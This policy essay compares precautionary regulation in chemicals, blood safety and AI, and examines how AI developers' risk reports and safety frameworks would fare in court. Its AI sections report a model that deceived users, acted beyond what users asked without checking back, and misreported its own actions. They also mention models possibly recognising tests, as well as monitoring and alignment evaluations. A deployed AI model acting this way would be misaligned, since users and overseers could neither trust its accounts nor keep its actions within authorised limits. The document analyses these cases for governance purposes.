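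The Commission did lose a companion case. On the day in 2018 that the General Court first ruled against Bayer, it annulled most of the restrictions on fipronil, another insecticide, in a case brought by BASF. The Commission had not assessed the consequences of acting and of not acting, as its own 2000 guidance on precaution required. It had reasonable grounds for suspicion and still lost most of the rule, because it had skipped a step that it had set for itself. (EU courts can fault inaction too, as they did in Sweden v Commission.)

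### The benzene decision

American judges set a harder legal test in 1980. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had reduced the workplace air limit for benzene, a solvent that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. The agency's policy was to assume that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and to set the lowest limit industry could achieve. It had not estimated how many workers the old limit would harm.

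The Supreme Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four, although the five did not all agree on the reason. In the leading opinion, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the law required OSHA to show that a *significant risk* was more likely than not at the existing limit. For example, he wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water could not be significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of death from breathing petrol fumes significant.

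Under the opinion, OSHA had to begin with a finding about the size of the risk. It had instead followed a policy that would have applied equally to a carcinogen that killed one worker in ten and to one that killed one in ten million. The finding did not have to be certain. OSHA could rely on cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and it could err on the side of protecting workers too much.

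OSHA did the analysis and restored the 1 part per million limit in 1987. It estimated that exposure to 10 parts per million throughout their careers would cause 95 of every 1,000 workers to die of leukaemia, nearly a hundred times the one in a thousand that Justice Stevens had thought significant. In principle, OSHA could have made the finding that the Court wanted earlier. Nicholson and Landrigan, two occupational health researchers, later estimated that the delay would cause between 30 and 490 deaths from leukaemia.

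OSHA could calculate those figures because rubber workers had breathed benzene for decades and researchers had records of their deaths. Nobody has comparable records for a new nanomaterial or an AI model. An agency bound by the benzene test may therefore be unable to act until people have died. But the test is an interpretation of one statute, and Congress can choose a different burden. In 2016, for example, it made missing information a sufficient reason to restrict a new chemical.

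### A sound conclusion on weak grounds

AI developers rarely have to defend their risk decisions before a judge, but it is useful to ask whether a judge would uphold those decisions if a regulator had made them on the same evidence.

In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* on the catastrophic risks from its models. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about the report, lists three kinds of risk: misaligned models, models that automate research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic supports its finding on misalignment with eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to do much harm without anyone noticing. Others concern the models' motives and the safeguards around them. Anthropic lists as a limitation that the models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

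Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They accepted that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but did not, and it asked for no redactions.

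A decision like this would be vulnerable in court even though the reviewers agreed with its conclusion. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that judges must assess an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave, so its lawyers cannot defend the action later on better grounds. The titanium dioxide judgments have a similar effect. A regulator that cleared Anthropic's models because of alignment tests would be vulnerable if those tests could not detect a problem. A regulator that cleared them because they lacked the ability to do great harm would have a better case, but it would have to make that finding again for each more capable successor.

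The result also depends on who has to prove what. Jurkovic and colleagues did not think the company had ruled out the hazard, which would be enough to keep a model off the market under a rule like the one for food additives. Under the benzene test, a regulator that tried to restrict the same model would probably lose, since even the critics thought the risk was low.

Anthropic's finding on automated research would face different problems. In February 2026, Anthropic rated as very low the risk that models could speed up AI development so much that people lose the ability to manage it. Most of its tests no longer distinguished one model from the next, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the survey did not adequately support the rating. A court would surely ask why a regulator had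 relied on 16 employees of the company it was regulating, even though expert opinion is legitimate evidence and these employees knew the models well.

By November METR had far more access. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated research since its previous report. A regulator can also revise a threshold, but judges will expect a good explanation if it does so as products approach the old one.

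Secrecy makes any such decision harder to defend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it. A judge could read such evidence in private, as judges already do with trade secrets. But rival companies and the public could not check whether the regulator had overlooked something, and the titanium dioxide companies won their case by showing that it had.

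### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. It expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the precautions that followed, including closer monitoring and an alignment evaluation that could block a model before staff used it.

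OpenAI's wording is almost the same as EFSA's on titanium dioxide. Whether a regulator could rely on it under the Pfizer judgment would depend on what the evaluations had found. If the model had broken into well-defended practice systems and the testers did not know how much further it could go, the regulator would have evidence of a hazard. If the testers had found nothing worrying but had run out of hard tasks, the case for precaution would be closer to conjecture. A regulator that writes "we cannot rule it out" should therefore always state what raised the suspicion.

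The next decision had firmer evidence. On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within authorised limits and one of reporting its own actions.

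OpenAI can withhold its own product for any reason. A regulator that blocked the release would have a reasonable case under the EU judgments. It could point to observed behaviour. Deception about completed work is also close to the harm itself, because a user who cannot trust a model's account of what it did may not discover a mistake in time. The restriction would also be fairly mild, since customers could keep using the earlier model and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (November 2026).

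The regulator would have to show that the comparison was sound. Suppose that the old model misreported its actions in 5% of 200 test runs and the new one in 8% of 200. Two models with the same underlying rate of misreporting would differ by at least that much about 22% of the time. With 2,000 runs each, chance would almost never produce such a gap. Even then, OpenAI could argue that a change in the test's instructions or grader had caused the gap. If the regulator had not checked for such a change, it would be repeating the titanium dioxide committee's mistake.

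The benzene test would be much harder to pass. Evidence that a model is worse than its predecessor doesn't show how dangerous either is, and the predecessor was already on sale. The regulator would need at least a rough estimate of how often deception would lead to serious harm in ordinary use. It might start from incidents with earlier models, if developers had reported them. It would also need to have set the bar before seeing the scores. A company can reasonably hold back its own model because it "didn't quite meet the bar", but a court would want to know where the bar was, who had set it and whether other developers' models had to clear it too.

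## Reviewing, replacing and lifting interim measures

In December 1999 the European Commission banned six phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic, from toys that children under three were meant to put in their mouths. Laboratories had no validated test for how much of the chemicals a child would swallow while sucking on a toy. An emergency ban could last only three months, so the Commission kept renewing it until legislators made it permanent in 2005. In the United States, Congress postponed a ban on saccharin for 18 months in 1977 and required a warning label on the sweetener in the meantime. The label also outlasted that period, and Congress repealed it in 2000.

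Both measures had an expiry date, but neither was temporary in practice. How long an interim measure lasts depends largely on what happens if officials miss a deadline, as the European Commission did with its criteria for endocrine disruptors.

### The EU's stand-in rule for endocrine disruptors

The EU's 2009 pesticide law and its 2012 law on biocides (products such as disinfectants and rat poison) in principle ban active substances that disrupt hormones in ways that may harm people. Legislators told the Commission to supply, by mid-December 2013, scientific criteria for identifying these substances, and wrote an interim rule to use until then.

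The interim rule relied on the EU's existing hazard classes for cancer and reproductive harm, in which category 1 is for known and presumed hazards and category 2 for suspected ones. A substance in category 2 for both cancer and reproductive harm counted as an endocrine disruptor. Officials could also count a substance in category 2 for reproductive harm if it had toxic effects on hormone-producing organs, according to the text quoted in *Endocrine Disrupting Chemical Wars* (Roger, 2016).

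The weedkiller amitrole met the second condition because it damages the thyroid, and the EU refused to renew its approval in 2016. But a chemical could meet the first condition without affecting hormones, since many chemicals cause tumours or reduce fertility in other ways. The rule also did not cover harm to wildlife or hormonal effects that had not led to either classification. For example, the EU's official classification of the fungicide fludioxonil covers only toxicity to aquatic life, but EFSA later identified fludioxonil as an endocrine disruptor. EDC-Free Europe's *Non renewal of four endocrine disrupting pesticides* (2025), a campaign letter, lists it among four such pesticides still awaiting action.

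### Sweden v Commission

The Commission had published draft criteria by 2013, but critics attacked them that summer as unscientific and bad for trade. The Commission decided to assess the economic effects before going further. Sweden complained in October 2013, and the Commission replied four months later that it planned an impact assessment and a public consultation. Sweden sued the Commission in July 2014. According to the Council of the European Union's *Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission* (2016), a note by the Council's lawyers, four other countries supported Sweden, as did the two institutions that had set the deadline, the Council and the European Parliament.

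The Commission argued that the deadline was only a target. The General Court of the European Union ruled against it on December 16, 2015. The court's press release, *Judgment in Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission* (2015), describes the Commission's duty as "clear, precise and unconditional". Neither the criticism of the draft nor the impact assessment, which the law did not require, changed the deadline. The court also held that legislators had already balanced trade against health, so the Commission could not reopen that question.

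The court was right. Costs matter when a regulator decides how much risk to accept, but they do not affect whether a chemical disrupts hormones. If costs had shaped the definition, the Commission could have weakened the ban without asking legislators to change it.

However, the judgment imposed no fine and set no new deadline. Food Packaging Forum's *EDCs* reports that a Commission representative said that day that the impact assessment would finish in 2016 and the criteria would follow. The Commission published new draft criteria in June 2016. Roger thought they showed that the Commission had not learned from the judgment.

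### The final criteria and the 2023 hazard classes

Under the final criteria, a substance is an endocrine disruptor if it has a harmful effect, acts on the hormone system, and causes the harm through that action. The link between the action and the harm has to be biologically plausible, but scientists do not have to prove every step. The criteria cover wildlife as well as people.

The Commission adopted the biocide criteria in September 2017. In October 2017 the European Parliament blocked the first version of the pesticide criteria because it exempted some chemicals designed to disrupt the hormones of pests. The Commission removed the exemption and adopted the pesticide criteria in April 2018. Both sets took effect in 2018, so the stand-in rule lasted between four and five years longer than legislators had intended.

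The criteria had no category for suspected endocrine disruptors. The EU added one in 2023, when it created hazard classes for endocrine disruption in its general law on classifying chemicals. One class covers human health and another covers the environment, and each is divided into known or presumed disruptors and suspected ones. Companies have had to apply the new classes to new substances since May 2025. A classification leads to a warning label and does not ban a chemical by itself, but regulators no longer need to use cancer as a proxy for hormonal harm.

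### The dispute over unlimited pesticide approvals

Better criteria have little effect if nobody applies them to products already on sale. The EU normally applies them when a pesticide's approval is due for renewal, generally every 10 to 15 years. Thin (2026) explains in *X Marks The Spot* that the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make most approvals unlimited in duration. The European Commission's *Simpler food and feed safety rules while upholding high health standards* presents the package as a response to repeated calls for faster and clearer procedures.

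The Endocrine Society, ESE and ESPE (2026), three scientific societies for hormone research and medicine, asked the European Parliament to reject the change. They also objected to letting some banned substances stay in use for five years on socio-economic grounds, and to extending the grace period after a ban from between 12 and 18 months to three years. They wrote that scheduled reviews had led the EU to ban 10 endocrine-disrupting pesticides since 2011. This is good evidence that the reviews find real problems, although the societies did not say how many reviews it took or whether targeted checks would have found the same pesticides.

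If new evidence about a pesticide appears at a random time, the average wait for the next review is half the interval between reviews, or 5 to 7.5 years for reviews every 10 to 15 years and 12.5 years for reviews every 25. With an unlimited approval, somebody has to decide to reopen the case. The Commission can already do this at any time, but the manufacturer would have little reason to help. In a letter published by PAN Europe, a network of groups opposed to pesticides, campaigners similarly argue that unlimited approvals shift the burden of proof from industry to public authorities.

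Supporters of the change point to EFSA's backlog. But in September 2026, 573 researchers and other experts wrote to the European Parliament that EFSA had said a modest increase in resources could speed up the work considerably, according to Økologisk Nu's *573 researchers and experts warn* (2026). If so, ending most scheduled reviews is an excessive response to a staffing problem.

EU governments took a middle position on September 30, supporting unlimited approvals only for low-risk substances. For most others, a first approval would last 15 years and later ones 25, according to The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers* (2026). PAN Europe's *EU Member States back weakening of pesticide safety* (2026) called this a limited improvement that did not make up for the rest. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, wants EFSA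 to have the right to request reassessment of substances with unlimited approval. The European Parliament will not vote until 2027, according to Boursorama's *Pesticides : le vote sur les autorisations illimitées repoussé à 2027* (2026).

Longer approvals make sense for substances that experts have already checked against the 2018 criteria and found to be low-risk. They are much harder to defend for a pesticide that the EU last approved under the stand-in rule, because its next review may be the first proper check for hormonal effects.

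### Surrogate tests for hepatitis

American blood banks had a better experience with a substitute test. By the 1970s they could screen donors for hepatitis B, but many patients still caught hepatitis from transfusions. Doctors called the disease "non-A, non-B" because they had not found the virus. In 1981 two studies linked it to donors with high levels of ALT, an enzyme that leaks from damaged livers. By their estimates, turning these donors away would prevent about 30% to 40% of cases and lose roughly 2% to 3% of donors. Antibodies from past hepatitis B infection also proved to be a useful marker.

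Blood banks adopted both surrogate tests in 1986 and 1987. Scientists identified the hepatitis C virus in 1989, and a specific test followed in May 1990. Donahue and colleagues (1992) measured how often heart surgery patients in Baltimore and Houston became infected in each period.

| Screening | Hepatitis C infections per unit of blood | Per million units |
|---|---|---|
| Before surrogate tests | 0.45% | 4,500 |
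| Surrogate tests | 0.19% | 1,900 |
| Surrogate tests and hepatitis C test | 0.03% | 300 |

If those hospitals were typical, infections fell by about 31,000 a year across 12 million units of blood after surrogate testing began. The tests probably didn't cause the whole fall, because blood banks were also turning away more donors at risk of HIV, some of whom carried hepatitis C. Canada did not adopt surrogate testing nationally, and its governments later agreed to pay more than C$1 billion to people infected through blood between 1986 and mid-1990.

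Surrogate testing continued for a time after the specific test was introduced. The specific test missed some infections until an improved version arrived in 1992, so there was good reason to keep the ALT test for a while. Once a better test existed, each surrogate needed a new justification. In January 1995 an expert panel convened by the National Institutes of Health recommended dropping the ALT test but keeping the antibody test, mainly because the antibody test still caught some donors with hepatitis B.

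### Donors who had lived in Britain

Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD) is a fatal brain disease that people caught by eating beef from cattle with mad cow disease. In 1999 nobody knew whether it could spread through blood, and no test existed to screen donors. That August the FDA asked blood banks to turn away anyone who had spent a total of six months or more in Britain between 1980 and 1996.

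The FDA expected to lose about 176,000 (2.2%) of the roughly 8 million people who gave blood each year, and to remove 87% of donors' total exposure. In 2002 it reduced the limit to three months and added restrictions on time spent elsewhere in Europe. It expected the combined rules to exclude about 5% of donors.

The suspicion behind the rule, that transfusions could spread vCJD, proved correct. From late 2003, British doctors identified four infections that had probably come from transfusions. Nobody has a good count of the infections the rule prevented in the United States, but it was probably very few and possibly none. No American is known to have caught vCJD from a transfusion, and even Britain, where most donors had been exposed for years, found only those four infections. Some infections, however, may never have caused symptoms.

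No suitable screening test for vCJD ever became available, but the epidemic faded. Annual deaths in Britain peaked at 28 in 2000, and there were hardly any after 2012. The FDA relaxed some of its European donor restrictions in April 2020, during a pandemic blood shortage, and dropped the British one in May 2022. Australian researchers estimated that ending their country's similar rule would add tens of thousands of donations a year, with roughly a one in a billion chance that a given unit would cause a case of vCJD.

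Some delay was reasonable because vCJD may take decades to appear. But the evidence had been improving for most of those 23 years, and the FDA's guidance had no expiry date that would have forced a decision. The people who would have benefited from more blood were mostly future patients, who could not have known that the rule affected them.

### Ways to end a measure

| Tool | Example | If officials do nothing |
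|---|---|---|
| Expiry of a permission | EU pesticide approvals | The product leaves the market, unless the law extends the approval |
| Expiry of a restriction | Phthalates in toys | The protection ends |
| Scheduled review | The EU's 2011 definition of nanomaterials | The old rule continues |
| Evidence trigger | Replacing a surrogate when a specific test is good enough | The old rule continues |
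| Default after a missed deadline | The stand-in rule for endocrine disruptors | A cruder rule applies |

When a permission is about to expire, the company that wants to keep selling has to argue for renewal, whereas when a restriction is about to expire, that task falls to the people it protects, unless officials do it for them. In 2006 the US Congress authorised rules on protecting chemical plants from terrorists, initially for three years, and then kept extending them. The rules lapsed in July 2023, though nobody had shown that the danger was over, after a senator blocked an extension that the House had passed by 409 votes to 1.

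A time limit on a permission protects people only if regulators keep to it. Under EU law, the Commission extends a pesticide's approval when a review runs late for reasons beyond the manufacturer's control. The fungicide boscalid's approval was due to expire in July 2018, but the Commission kept extending it. In February 2025 the General Court ruled, in a group of cases that included boscalid, that the Commission could not grant such extensions automatically.

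A trigger tied to evidence avoids arbitrary dates, but someone has to specify the evidence and decide when it is sufficient. For example, a blood service might have agreed to stop ALT testing once the specific test was good enough that ALT caught fewer than one extra infection per million donations. At a loss of 1.6% of donations, continuing past that point would mean discarding 16,000 units per million to prevent less than one infection. If this trigger had been written down in 1990, researchers would have known what to measure, and blood banks would have had a reason to pay for the study.

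### Revisions to AI safety frameworks

Companies that develop advanced AI usually write their own interim rules and can therefore change them. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. They noted that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is adapting sensibly or backing away from its commitments.

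Anthropic does keep such a log, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and on a web page with dated explanations (2026).

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Routine tests at six months instead of three; no fixed sixfold safety margin | Frequent tests were rushed, and nobody could predict the right margin |
| March 2025 | No promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Dangerous capabilities do not come in neat levels |
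| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and jailbreaks were a likelier route to misuse |
| February 2026 | Strictest safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry | One company could not achieve them alone |
| April and July 2026 | New wording for the automated-research threshold | The old wording was unclear |

Anthropic based the 2024 changes on experience. It had finished one round of tests three days late and admitted that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. A longer interval between rounds may well have produced better tests. Dropping the sixfold margin is harder to assess, because the company had no evidence that a smaller margin was safe. It had learned only that its methods could not support a precise figure, and a toxicologist in that position would normally keep the default margin.

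The timing of the May 2025 change makes it look worse. Anthropic narrowed the security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. The argument about insiders was plausible, but narrowing a standard so soon before its first use gives outsiders little assurance.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework, reserving the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to publicly announce any such change and to keep its protections stronger than that developer's.

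### Better evidence or commercial pressure

Anthropic's original policy committed it to keeping the risks from its models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and gave several reasons (Anthropic, 2026). Its biology tests could no longer show that risks were low, but they could not show that risks were high either, and more powerful models were available by the time a long laboratory trial finished. Governments had also moved slowly on AI safety, and some of the old policy's safeguards might be impossible without help. The research institute RAND had described its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

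The company also argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Under the new policy, it must delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if its competitors all have strong protections that it has yet to match. Otherwise, it says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

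Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the changes, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the day of the release that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought the commitments were binding. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI preferred honesty about constraints to promises that the company would not keep, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

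Anthropic dropped the unconditional commitment in the rewrite mainly because of competition. It did not claim that better evidence about risk explained the change. The evidence had become less conclusive, which by itself would be a reason to keep safeguards strict. Anthropic presented competition as a concern about safety across the industry, and it may be right, but a company that simply wanted to keep selling could make the same argument. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong protections, had not yet arisen.

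The new policy also added a requirement that Anthropic publish regular risk reports, in some cases with outside review, and a list of safety goals. The goals are not binding, but they seem to have had some effect. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), in October the company completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months ahead of its target date.

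### A threshold that Anthropic said it had met

The automated-research threshold was the most important test of the new policy in 2026. Anthropic counts it as met if, among other conditions, automation plausibly explains much of a doubling in the pace of AI progress. In July the company clarified that the threshold would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if it would have been much slower without AI tools. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR later used the company's private figures to calculate that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97.

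On November 10 Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Narrowing a threshold just as a company approaches it would normally be a bad sign, but a company that was only trying to avoid its own rules would probably have waited. Anthropic's newest model did not meet the threshold, and most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it by July. Using a forecast was also sensible, because figures on past progress arrive too late to guide a decision. However, outsiders cannot check the forecast, much of which Anthropic has kept confidential.

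It is less clear what meeting the threshold required. The policy lists plans for better security, monitoring and alignment tests, but the stricter measures are recommendations that Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and calls for laws on testing, outside evaluators and the pace of development.

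The pause is good evidence that a company will sometimes accept a commercial cost without a binding rule. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses, and a competitor under more financial pressure might never start one.

Companies could make their frameworks more dependable, even without knowing the right thresholds, by delaying any change that weakens a commitment. Changes to Anthropic's policy need approval from its board, in consultation with an outside trust, but can take effect on the day the company publishes them. A 90-day delay for weakening changes would give outsiders time to object and prevent last-minute revisions before a release. Urgent corrections that strengthen a safeguard could still take effect at once.

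Missed deadlines also need consequences. Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months. It could commit to restricting its newest model to vetted users if a report is more than a month late, until outside reviewers have commented on the report. The company would then lose revenue for every week of delay, whereas the European Commission lost nothing while its endocrine criteria were overdue.
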